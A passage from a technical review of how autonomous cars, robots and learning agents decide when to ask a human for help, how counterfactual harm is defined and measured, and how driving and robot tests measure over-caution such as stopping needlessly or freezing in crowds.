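Such problems require a careful definition of success. Suppose an agent has tried neither of two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell them apart without help. Some earlier guarantees compare the agent with a reference policy only from the state the agent has already reached. By that standard, an agent trapped in the low-reward state does perfectly well, because no action there earns more than any other. The researchers place Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee in this group. In their own comparison, the researchers run the mentor and the agent for T steps each from the same start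 and compare their total rewards, so the trapped agent's loss grows with every step.

They prove that an algorithm with a small total regret in the catastrophe problem also earns nearly as much as the mentor:

lost reward ≤ (T + 1) · total regret in the catastrophe problem

An action the mentor would not have taken can make bad states more likely. Because rewards are between 0 and 1, a bad state can reduce total reward over T steps by at most T. Ignoring logarithms and other factors, lost reward and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so lost reward per step approaches zero as T grows. This improves on the earlier paper's rate for questions, but with n = 10 the agent would still ask on about 53% of a million steps.

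Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs perfect distances between situations, full knowledge of the current state, and a calculation over the class of policies that takes a lot of computing power. Starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to cover the whole space of situations by asking.

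The agent must also learn from the answers for its rate of questions to fall. A train-and-deploy agent that discards them would ask the same question on every snowy road.

### Robots that ask when several plans seem plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot guided by a language model should ask a person. The model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. Engineers use held-out tasks to set a threshold that the correct step's probability should fall below at most, say, 10% of the time. If exactly one step passes, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks the person to choose.

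For example, someone tells the robot to bring the cup when there are two on the table. The model gives the red cup 0.50, the blue cup 0.42 and a glass 0.08. Both cups are above the threshold of 0.3, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the person had said "the red cup" and the model had given it 0.95, the robot would have fetched it without asking.

In this example, the steps that pass include the correct one at least 90% of the time, so if the person always answers correctly, the robot also chooses correctly at least 90% of the time. The guarantee limits how often the robot chooses wrongly but not how often it asks, and it will ask often if its model separates the options poorly. Like other conformal guarantees, this one may fail in an unfamiliar kitchen. The model might give a score of 0.95 to putting a steel pan in the microwave there, in which case only that step would pass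 and the robot wouldn't ask for help.

### Agents that ask too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether an agent that has learned the wrong goal asks for help at the right moment. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent had learned to run to the right and often jumped straight over the coin.

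The agent could ask for help from an expert program trained on levels with the coin in random places. It decided when to ask using one of five rules based on its uncertainty about the next action, such as asking when the probability of the most likely action was low. On 1,000 test levels, the agent did better with each rule than without help. But it asked mostly when it reached the wall at the far right, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. The agent can sometimes go back in a game, but asking this late would be too late for a car that had already left the road.

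Anomaly detectors that examined the image or the agent's internal features did somewhat better than the five uncertainty rules. Asking for help equally often but at random moments also clearly beat those rules, and roughly matched the best detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked because some came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better timing could help, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did much better than asking at random, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the game image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges.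 The researchers conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all. Running right was enough in training, so the network didn't need to learn what a coin looked like, and a detector that relies on its features can't detect that the coin has moved.

The experiment covers only one game and one training algorithm, but the same failure could occur elsewhere. For example, a car whose network ignores road texture would not ask for help on ice.

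### Deciding when to take control back

An agent that hands over control also has to decide when to resume it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) points out that many systems, including the robots of Ren and colleagues, decide only when to ask. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, contains grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. At every step, a coordination policy chooses whether a novice program or an expert program acts. The novice has mastered the training tasks, but the test tasks differ, and the coordination policy can't practise with the expert beforehand.

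Each step the expert takes reduces the score by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, its average is 0.2 points per step. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 points per expert step, so leaving the whole task to the expert yields a net 5 points. With α = 1, it yields 0. The benchmark combines scores across several values of α because the appropriate penalty for using help varies between applications.

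The researchers also had to choose among candidate policies without seeing the test tasks. To simulate an agent that faces unfamiliar tasks and can get help from a better one, they trained a deliberately weakened novice on only a few of the training tasks, then had the normal novice act as its expert on all of them. But to weaken the novice by the right amount, they needed to know how well the normal novice performed on the test tasks, and this information isn't available for unforeseen situations.

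Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to the simple form of the policies the methods consider, rather than to errors in choosing among them. Engineers therefore have no standard rule for when to ask for help that they can adopt without testing it on their own system.

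### Expert advice while learning to drive

An agent can also ask for advice during training, so that it needs less help later. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) trains a car in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions that have no traffic signals. The expert, available only during training, is CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, which has access to the positions of all vehicles, including those the car can't see.

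The car's network has several output heads, each trained on a different part of the data and each predicting a range of possible returns. Disagreement between the heads about the worst returns measures epistemic uncertainty. The spread of the worst returns for the chosen action measures aleatoric uncertainty. The car requests advice from an expert when either measure exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent values. It then follows the expert for several steps and must wait several more before requesting advice again. A budget limits the share of training steps with advice.

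The table shows how often the car crossed successfully at one T-junction and two four-way junctions that were not in the training data. Traffic density is the number of vehicles as a share of the maximum.

| | Success, density 0.75 | Success, density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Budget 25%, five steps at a time | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Budget 50%, five steps at a time | 73.5% | 60.7% |
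| Budget 75%, five steps at a time | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| Budget 50%, one step at a time | 67.3% | 52.7% |

The car did worse with a budget of 75% than with no advice, and the researchers think it came to rely on the expert too much. These results rose to 72.1% and 59.3% when the car could stop following the expert once its own action was probably better. Single steps of advice brought no clear benefit, perhaps because one step shows too little of a manoeuvre to learn from.

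These differences are uncertain because the best setting gained five to seven percentage points over no advice, while results for the same setting typically varied by about three to seven points between runs. The test junctions were also new examples of a familiar kind of place.

Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a rule for use after training, when no expert is available. The car brakes to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of the values in a validation set. At density 0.75, the success rate rose from 73.5% to 76%. Because the rule relies on aleatoric uncertainty, it may not react to an unfamiliar road surface.

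### Slow, mistaken and overworked helpers

In the theories of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres while a remote operator takes ten seconds to understand the scene. Even if it can ask for help, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre to keep it safe while it waits. Sinha and colleagues' drone planner accounts for this delay by keeping its landing sites within reach until an answer arrives.

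The helper may also be wrong. The guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so if the mentor has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent's chance may be little higher. Plaut and colleagues (2024) argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. A mentor who is reliable on ordinary roads may not be reliable on ice, particularly if they see the road only through a camera. Abouelazm and colleagues score the expert's actions by the same rewards as the car's own, so the car can learn that some advice was bad. A deployed agent that receives no rewards can't learn this way.

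When nobody is available to help, Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper, an agent might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their current model doesn't include this kind of learning. An autonomous car could likewise learn caution from a skid it recovers from, but only if it keeps learning after deployment.

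Frequent questions also use up the helper's time. If each of 1,000 cars asks once every ten minutes and every answer takes a minute, 100 operators will be busy on average. Raising the threshold for asking reduces their work, but the cars then handle more unfamiliar situations alone. YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to each step of help regardless of the number of requests, so it doesn't account for a shortage of operators. One snowfall can make the roads unfamiliar to every car in a city, and the requests will then arrive together, leaving operators less time for each.

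## Reasoning about what would have happened otherwise

When a car skids on an unfamiliar road and recovers, its engineers can use the event to make the next version more careful, but they need to know whether a different action would have prevented the skid. This is a retrospective counterfactual question, like those engineers address when they replay real crashes in simulation with a different driver.

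### Working out an alternative outcome

The standard tool for such questions is a *structural causal model*, which has a formula for each measured quantity in terms of its causes. Some of the causes are hidden conditions that nobody measured. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use models of this kind, which answer a retrospective question in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden conditions from what happened.
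2. Keep those conditions and change the action.
3. Use the formulas to predict the new outcome.

Suppose a car brakes hard at 15 metres per second and stops after 22.9 metres. Its engineers want to know how far it would have travelled if it had been going at 10 metres per second. The stopping distance d depends on the speed v, the friction μ between tyres and road, and the acceleration due to gravity g, which is 9.81 metres per second squared:

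d = v² / (2μg)

Friction is the hidden condition. A stop from 15 metres per second in 22.9 metres implies a friction coefficient μ of 15² / (2 × 9.81 × 22.9), or about 0.5. With the same friction, a stop from 10 metres per second would have taken 10² / (2 × 9.81 × 0.5), or about 10.2 metres.

An engineer who skipped the first step and assumed a typical friction coefficient of 0.7 would get 7.3 metres. If the car had knocked over a traffic cone 9 metres from where it began to brake, the engineer would wrongly conclude that at the lower speed the car would have stopped before reaching the cone.

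The evidence may fit more than one explanation. Friction of 0.7 would also account for the 22.9 metres if the brakes took 0.43 seconds to respond. In that case, a stop from 10 metres per second would have taken 11.6 metres. If the two explanations are equally probable, the best estimate is the average of their predictions, about 10.9 metres.

The answer also depends on using the right formula. If the road had normal grip except for a slippery patch that began 12 metres along, the slower car would have stopped after 7.3 metres, before reaching the patch. On an unfamiliar surface, engineers may not know which formula applies.

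### A measure of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson use retrospective counterfactuals to define harm. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients saved who would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
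| Patients killed who would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

An agent that compares only survival rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors consistently prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. Similarly, two emergency manoeuvres could cause the same number of injuries, while only one endangers a cyclist who would otherwise have been safe.

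The definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, written ā. If the agent took action a in situation x and the outcome was y, then

harm = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. P, calculated using the three steps above, is the probability of y* given what actually happened. U measures how good a result is for the person affected. Because of the maximum, the formula counts only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

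Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. Half of the patients who die after treatment 2 would have survived without it, so the expected harm given a death is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2, compared with zero for treatment 1.

Benefit has the mirror-image definition, and an action's average advantage over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises average utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the utility:

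penalised utility = U − λ · harm

Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 for any λ above zero.

This penalty has a different effect from a penalty on variance. Suppose Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can cancel the investment and return the $80, scale it up or down, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. If the assistant subtracts 0.004 times the variance, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, cancelling scores 80, and the best rescaling scores 62.5, so the assistant cancels. This lowers Alice's expected return by $20 to remove a risk she had chosen, although the trade would have increased her return whatever happened. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never lowers her expected return.

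### The choice of default

Someone has to choose the default action in the formula, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. In their example, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is not giving him the clubs, she has done no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

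A car's default could be to continue, to stop, or to do what a careful human driver would do. Whichever default the designers choose, a car that follows it will count as harmless, because the actual and imagined actions are then identical. The formula therefore assigns no harm to a car that halts on a motorway and causes a crash behind it if the default is to stop, or to a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian if the default is to continue. A careful driver's behaviour is probably a better default than either, but in a novel situation the designers may not know what a careful driver would do.

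### Harm after the environment changes

Richens and colleagues also make a claim about agents that can't reason counterfactually. They define a *factual objective* as the average of any score that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Such scores include ordinary rewards and penalties, as well as the outputs of reward models trained on human feedback. An action is *strictly harmful* if another action causes less harm and has at least as high an average utility.

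The researchers prove that, for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise can give a strictly harmful action the highest score, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. The proof requires at least two actions besides the default, and outcomes must matter enough that the best result of any of these actions is better than the worst result of any other.

Suppose a designer notices that treatment 2 kills patients, so they score deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1. The agent now chooses treatment 1. Later, the treatments swap effects, so that treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. The survival rate is still 80% for both, so every factual score is the same as before and the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one. Retraining doesn't help, because the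 new data look just like the old data.

Richens and colleagues prove that the harm penalty never has this problem, but the proof assumes that the agent knows the new causal model, which it can't learn from outcome data. Half of untreated patients survive and a fifth of treated patients die, so for either treatment, the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. An agent with the right objective but only these data couldn't tell the treatments apart. The researchers also describe how to calculate an upper limit on harm when the model is unknown, but here the limit is 20% for both treatments.

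The theorem shows that a damaging change exists for every factual objective, but does not establish how likely such a change is. Richens and colleagues give one fairly realistic example, using a model of the drug aripiprazole based on data from randomised trials. The most effective dose was 19.3 milligrams a day, and a harm penalty with λ = 100 lowered it to 17.3. Near the most effective dose, lowering the dose enough to lose 2% of the benefit removed 90% of the harm. A variance penalty also favoured lower doses. But when the researchers changed the model so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation, the variance penalty selected a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the best one.

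The first time a car drives on a snowy road, the harm penalty would be only as reliable as the car's causal model. Engineers would have to combine the penalty with a way to represent uncertainty about that model, such as an ensemble.

### Objections to the definition

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides definitions of harm into counterfactual and causal ones. Under a counterfactual definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Under a causal definition, it harms them if it is a cause of the harm.

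Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise can miss harm when a second threat is waiting. Suppose a car hits a cyclist whom a lorry would otherwise have hit a second later, with the same injuries. The cyclist would have been no better off if the car had missed, so the comparison shows no harm. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. Richens and colleagues address it with a second version of their formula, which counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. The lorry did not actually hit the cyclist. If we hold that fixed, the cyclist would have been unhurt without the car, so under this formula the car did harm.

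Someone has to decide when to use this version. Richens and colleagues discuss a thief who steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a second thief from stealing $2. Intuitively, the first thief harmed Bob. They compare this with a case in which Alice cannot rescue Bob from being tortured to death, so she shoots him to spare him. Some philosophers argue that this does not harm him. The two cases have the same causal model. To match both intuitions, Richens and colleagues count only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shooting. They accept that the question of whether Alice harmed Bob has no single answer until someone specifies which effects count.

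Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have proposed a causal definition that aims to settle such cases with one rule. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an action is harmful if it caused an outcome worse than a set standard and some alternative could have led to a better one. Richens and colleagues object that the rule classifies too many actions as harmful. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier from a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue and the other will shoot if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Under the rule, the officer's inaction still counts as harmful, because we are allowed to imagine the rescue while assuming that the first sharpshooter doesn't shoot.

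The causal rule and the method of Richens and colleagues both hold some events fixed while imagining others differently. The causal rule considers every choice of which events to hold fixed, which produces false accusations. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the user, which may be acceptable when a person is judging a past event. But the designers of an autonomous car would have to choose the default action and the relevant effects in advance, including for situations they have not foreseen.

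### A driving model that criticises its own plan

Counterfactual VLA, the driving model that Peng and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and two universities, checks its plans before carrying them out, so its questions are interventional. It works in up to four steps:

1. The model receives two seconds of video from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes a draft plan for the next 6.4 seconds, which lists changes of speed, turns and lane changes with their times.
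2. It then either goes directly to step 4 or writes a short critique of the draft.
3. After a critique, it writes a revised plan.
4. It converts the final plan into a path for the car.

In one scene, a pedestrian was finishing crossing the road and cars were queued ahead. The draft plan was to accelerate for 1.8 seconds and then hold a constant speed. After a critique that mentioned the pedestrian, the model shortened the acceleration and added half a second of braking.

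The researchers collected training examples from the model's own mistakes. They started with a version that wrote plans but no critiques, and had it produce six paths for each training scene. They then gave it the correct plan, which simple rules had extracted from the human driver's recorded motion, and had it produce six more. They kept a scene if the best path from the model's own plan was on average more than 0.5 metres from the human's and the correct plan reduced this error. The model's draft plan was probably at fault in these scenes, since replacing it improved the path.

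A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the critiques. It received the video, the faulty draft and the human driver's plan. It had to explain in at most 80 words why the draft was worse, without revealing that it knew what the human had done. This usually produced about 200,000 examples. During training, the researchers left the faulty drafts out of the score so that the model would not learn to imitate them.

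Nobody simulated what would have happened under the faulty drafts. A program that already knew the preferred answer wrote the explanations, so they may sound plausible without being correct. A plan counts as correct merely by matching what a human driver did in a recorded scene.

The model learned when to write a critique from a mixture of examples with and without critiques, and has no separate rule for deciding. It wrote critiques more often in scenes where its errors were larger, such as turns, lane changes and encounters with pedestrians, and rarely when it was simply following another car.

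### Results on recorded drives

Peng and colleagues trained the model on 80,000 hours of human driving in 25 countries and tested it on about 73,000 examples kept out of training. The table covers versions that did not receive the planned route. The path error is the average distance in metres between the human's path and the closest of six paths from the model.

| | Path error | Paths with a collision | Paths leaving the road | Critique or reasoning written |
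|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 | 2.44% | 7.20% | never |
| Plan, then path | 0.841 | 2.24% | 6.25% | never |
| Reasoning, plan, then path | 0.802 | 2.06% | 6.17% | always |
| Counterfactual VLA, first round | 0.765 | 1.91% | 6.01% | 14.8% |
| Counterfactual VLA, second round | 0.765 | 1.94% | 5.83% | 8.3% |

For the second round, the researchers collected new mistakes from the first-round model and trained on those.

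The paper's abstract reports a 20.5% improvement in safety, while its introduction reports 14.7%. Both figures follow from the collision rates in the table, but they use different baselines. The 20.5% figure compares the second-round model (1.94%) with one that writes no plan (2.44%). The 14.7% figure compares the first-round model (1.91%) with one that writes a plan but no critique (2.24%), so it is the better measure of what the new training added. When the models also received the route, the collision rate fell from 1.96% to 1.77% in the first round and 1.74% in the second, a reduction of 10% to 11%.

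These were open-loop tests, which compared the model's paths with recorded traffic. The data belong to NVIDIA, which makes it hard for others to check the results. The test examples also came from the same collection as the training data, so they provide little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar situations.

Further tests show how much the critiques themselves contributed. The first column below gives the error of the best of six paths, as before, and the second gives the average error of all six.

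| | Best path | All six paths |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then path | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, with further training on the difficult scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, critiques switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA, model decides | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, critiques always on | 0.932 | 2.114 |

About two-thirds of the improvement in the best path remained when the researchers switched the critiques off. A model trained on the same difficult scenes without any critiques did about equally well. Averaged over all six paths, Counterfactual VLA was more accurate with its critiques off than when it decided for itself when to use them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra training on difficult scenes, although the researchers did not report collision rates for these comparisons.

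Writing more critiques did not reliably make the model's paths more accurate. When the researchers gave critiques more weight in training, the model wrote them in 23.4% of scenes instead of 14.8%, and its paths became less accurate. In another version, the larger model wrote critiques for all the labelled scenes, including easy ones, instead of only for selected scenes. That version wrote critiques in 67% of scenes. Its best path was slightly worse than with the selected scenes, but its average path was slightly better.

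The critiques move the plan towards what a human would probably do, so they don't consistently make the car more careful and can make it go faster. In one example, the model shortened a planned 4.5 seconds of braking to 0.3 seconds because the road ahead was mostly clear. In another, it added acceleration through an empty junction with a green light. Some revisions were mistakes. On a straight road, the model replaced a sound plan with a needless lane change because the left lane looked less busy. At a junction, it planned to wait for the full 6.4 seconds because of a red light, but the human driver was waiting for another vehicle and moved off after 4.5 seconds.

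### Counterfactual labels for robots

Other projects use counterfactuals only to prepare training data. Peng and colleagues describe CAST, which generates counterfactual pairs of instructions and actions to help robots follow instructions better. For example, if a recording shows a robot driving past a doorway, a new label could pair the same view with an instruction to go through the doorway and a movement that does so. The robot's model learns from these pairs but doesn't check its own plans when it is in use. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites both CAST and CHOP, a more recent project that uses counterfactual labels based on human preferences to help robots that navigate by camera avoid obstacles.

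Labels of this kind could give a robot examples of actions missing from its recordings. They add knowledge only if the labelled action would have worked in that scene.

### Counterfactual text and a tendency to stop

Oh and Lee doubt that writing counterfactuals gives driving models a better understanding of cause and effect. They point out that earlier systems, including Counterfactual VLA, mostly use interventional questions. Their experiment uses retrospective ones, such as whether a collision would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

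The researchers combined three existing collections of driving videos into a set of 8,005 clips, some with accidents and some without. A large vision-language model labeled each clip. They then trained five smaller models, each in two versions. Both versions state whether there is an accident and whether the car carrying the camera is involved, describe the scene, and then choose to stop, slow down or keep speed. One version also writes a counterfactual question and answer just before this choice.

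The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the counterfactual text, for four kinds of test clip.

| | Should stop | Should keep speed | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 47.5 → 60.3 | 64.4 → 50.6 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 38.8 → 54.3 | 74.1 → 66.1 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 53.1 → 56.1 | 65.9 → 63.2 |
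| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 60.9 → 75.6 | 49.4 → 32.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 47.9 → 72.3 | 53.3 → 28.7 |

All five models became better at stopping when they should but worse at keeping speed when they should. They recognised more accidents but also reported more that had not happened. VideoLLaMA2-7B's false reports rose from about 47% to 71% of accident-free clips. In a separate test on normal driving videos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 25% of cases without counterfactual training and 69% with it.

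The models did not become better at driving decisions overall. Half of the test clips called for keeping speed, a quarter for slowing down and a quarter for stopping, so a program that always kept speed would score 50%. On this mix of clips, overall accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell for three, staying between about 42% and 53%.

The shift remained after Oh and Lee trained two of the models further with reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gain in correct stops was 24 percentage points both before and after one form of this training. When they removed the reward for stopping, the gain was still 17.7 points.

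### What the models look at

If counterfactual training taught the models what causes accidents, they should rely more on the part of the image that shows the cause. Oh and Lee measured how much the image regions that influenced each model's words overlapped with the object that caused the accident. Before reinforcement learning, counterfactual training changed this overlap by at most about one percentage point in the two models they examined. For example, the overlap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B's driving decisions went from 19.8% to 19.9%. After reinforcement learning, the differences were somewhat larger, up to 2.6 points, but the overlap remained low.

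They also hid parts of the video before the collision and recorded how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions mainly when the researchers hid the object that caused the accident. The models did not make this distinction. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning:

| Hidden part of the video | Decision changed, no counterfactual text | Decision changed, with counterfactual text |
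|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% |
| Unrelated object | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Random background | 45.8% | 51.9% |

Hiding a patch of background changed about half of the decisions, so these models were unstable whether or not they wrote counterfactuals. The test is good evidence that counterfactual training did not make them attend to causes, but weaker evidence about models that make steadier decisions.

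Oh and Lee conclude that the counterfactual text changes which actions the models favour without improving their understanding of the scene. The order of the answers supports part of this conclusion. Each model states whether there is an accident before it writes the counterfactual, so the text it writes can't cause the extra accident reports. Training on such text must have changed how the model responds to the video in general.

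The wording of the examples may have contributed to the models' tendency to stop. For clips without an accident, the counterfactual describes an imagined one, such as a collision that would follow if the car ahead suddenly stopped. Models with counterfactual training therefore learned to write about accidents even for safe scenes. A comparison with other text of the same length, or with harmless counterfactuals, would show whether counterfactuals themselves cause the tendency.

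The labels were also imperfect. In a check of 100 clips, reviewers found 86 usable and 14 with serious errors or invented details. Oh and Lee report the same trends on the usable clips, but one of the five models became worse at stopping. The percentages imply that only nine of these clips called for a stop, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What this means for Counterfactual VLA

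Oh and Lee say that their findings may not apply to specialised driving models such as Counterfactual VLA, and there are good reasons for that caution. They trained on 6,661 clips, while Peng and colleagues had millions. Oh and Lee's models write about a past event and then choose one of three actions, whereas Counterfactual VLA criticises its own plan and is rewarded in training for matching the human driver's plan, whether that is faster or slower. Its published revisions include added lane changes and acceleration, which don't fit a simple tendency to stop.

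One of Oh and Lee's experiments is closer to ordinary driving. They trained a model to predict paths on an existing dataset, with and without their interventional counterfactual examples. On 5,119 test scenes, adding the examples reduced the share of predicted paths that moved at least half a metre sideways from 6.6% to 1.9%. In scenes where the human driver did move sideways, the share fell from 18.9% to 5.6%. Because most recorded driving is straight ahead, a model that rarely turns can have a low average error without interpreting the scene correctly. Peng and colleagues don't report how often their model turned or braked with and without critiques, so their results don't show whether it had this problem. Their model did follow the human path more closely on a measure designed to capture turns, which is some evidence that it didn't.

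The criticism applies more directly to how we interpret the critiques. A larger model wrote them in both studies, and neither training method checks that the text depends on the right part of the image. Oh and Lee also cite CausalDriveBench, a test on which driving models' answers to causal questions did not correlate with the accuracy of their paths. Lower path error therefore can't establish that Counterfactual VLA understands the consequences of its plans. The model's accuracy with critiques switched off supports the same conclusion.

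It would be useful to apply the masking test to Counterfactual VLA by hiding the pedestrian in the crossing scene. If the model still added the braking, its critique would not depend on the pedestrian. Researchers could also run the rejected drafts in a simulator to measure how often the predicted problem would have occurred.

Oh and Lee's two models generate sentences in the form of retrospective counterfactuals, but neither carries out the three steps of the braking example. They don't infer a hidden condition such as friction and use it to calculate a new outcome. The experiment therefore tests a way of training models on counterfactual language, and doesn't show whether a driving model with an explicit causal model would do better.

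## How caution is measured in driving and robot tests

A count of collisions alone would rank a car that never moves as the safest on the road, so a measure of caution also has to record what the car failed to do because it was cautious.

Suppose researchers test two policies on 100 runs each:

| | Completed | Crashed | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Policy B | 70 | 1 | 29 |

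If the penalty for a crash is *c* times the penalty for getting stuck, and a completed run has no penalty, A's total is 6*c* + 4 and B's is *c* + 29. B is therefore better only if a crash is more than five times as bad as getting stuck. That is probably not true for a toy car among foam blocks, but a crash among pedestrians is far more than five times as bad.

The 100 runs are also better evidence that B's caution causes delays than that it prevents crashes. If both policies had the same crash rate, chance would split seven crashes at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. Chance would almost never produce a difference as large as 4 delays against 29. Crashes are rarer than delays, so a small test can show that a policy is slow without showing that it is safe.

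### What each measure leaves out

Novelty-detection scores such as AUROC measure how well an agent distinguishes unfamiliar situations from familiar ones, but not how it responds. A car could flag every snowy road as unfamiliar and still drive at full speed.

*Calibration* compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. If 1% of drives fail, a car that predicts a 1% chance of failure before every drive is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions are useless for deciding when to slow down.

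*Collisions and infractions*, often counted per kilometre, measure harm more directly. A plain count gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death, and it improves if the car doesn't drive.

*Progress* is the distance covered, usually expressed as a share of the route or of the distance a reference driver would have covered. The same slowdown reduces progress equally whether the car is responding to ice or to a shadow.

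The *help rate* is the share of steps or runs in which the agent asks for help. A rate of 10% could mean that the agent asks in every novel situation and in no familiar one, or that it asks at random. The rate also doesn't measure whether the agent asks in time. Timing was the main problem in Trinh and colleagues' video game, where the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin.

*Time to collision* is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is 2 seconds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated encounters by the lowest value of a measure of this kind and classifies those that stay above 2 seconds as free of risk. But a car travelling 5 metres behind a lorry on a motorway is in danger, and if both move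 at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite. The measure also needs an obstacle with a definite position and speed, which a flock of birds lacks, as Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E*.

### The freezing robot

Roboticists call the extreme case of over-caution the *freezing robot problem*. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot moving through a crowd whose paths it can't predict exactly. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements.

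Suppose four people walk abreast, a metre apart, down a corridor 4 metres wide. If a robot can only predict each person's sideways position to within half a metre, the four predictions together cover the whole width. No path avoids all of them, so a planner that requires such a path will stop the robot.

Better predictions alone may not keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names overly conservative predictions as one cause, but accepts that a robot with perfect knowledge of everyone's path can still freeze. Trautman and Krause argue that neither the prediction of individuals nor its uncertainty has much to do with the problem. In the corridor, four people who keep walking abreast leave no gap, however precisely the robot predicts their paths. In practice, one of them would step aside, so the robot needs a model of how people and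 robots make room for each other.

This affects how engineers interpret over-caution. More data or a less pessimistic objective may help a car that gets stuck because it overestimates an unfamiliar risk, but neither change addresses the cause when the car's planner assumes that nobody will ever let it in.

A robot's freezes are easy to count, and *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports how often they occurred alongside the success rate. Its method steers the robot away from places where it might freeze. In difficult scenarios, the method reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods and raised success rates by up to 50%.

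### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

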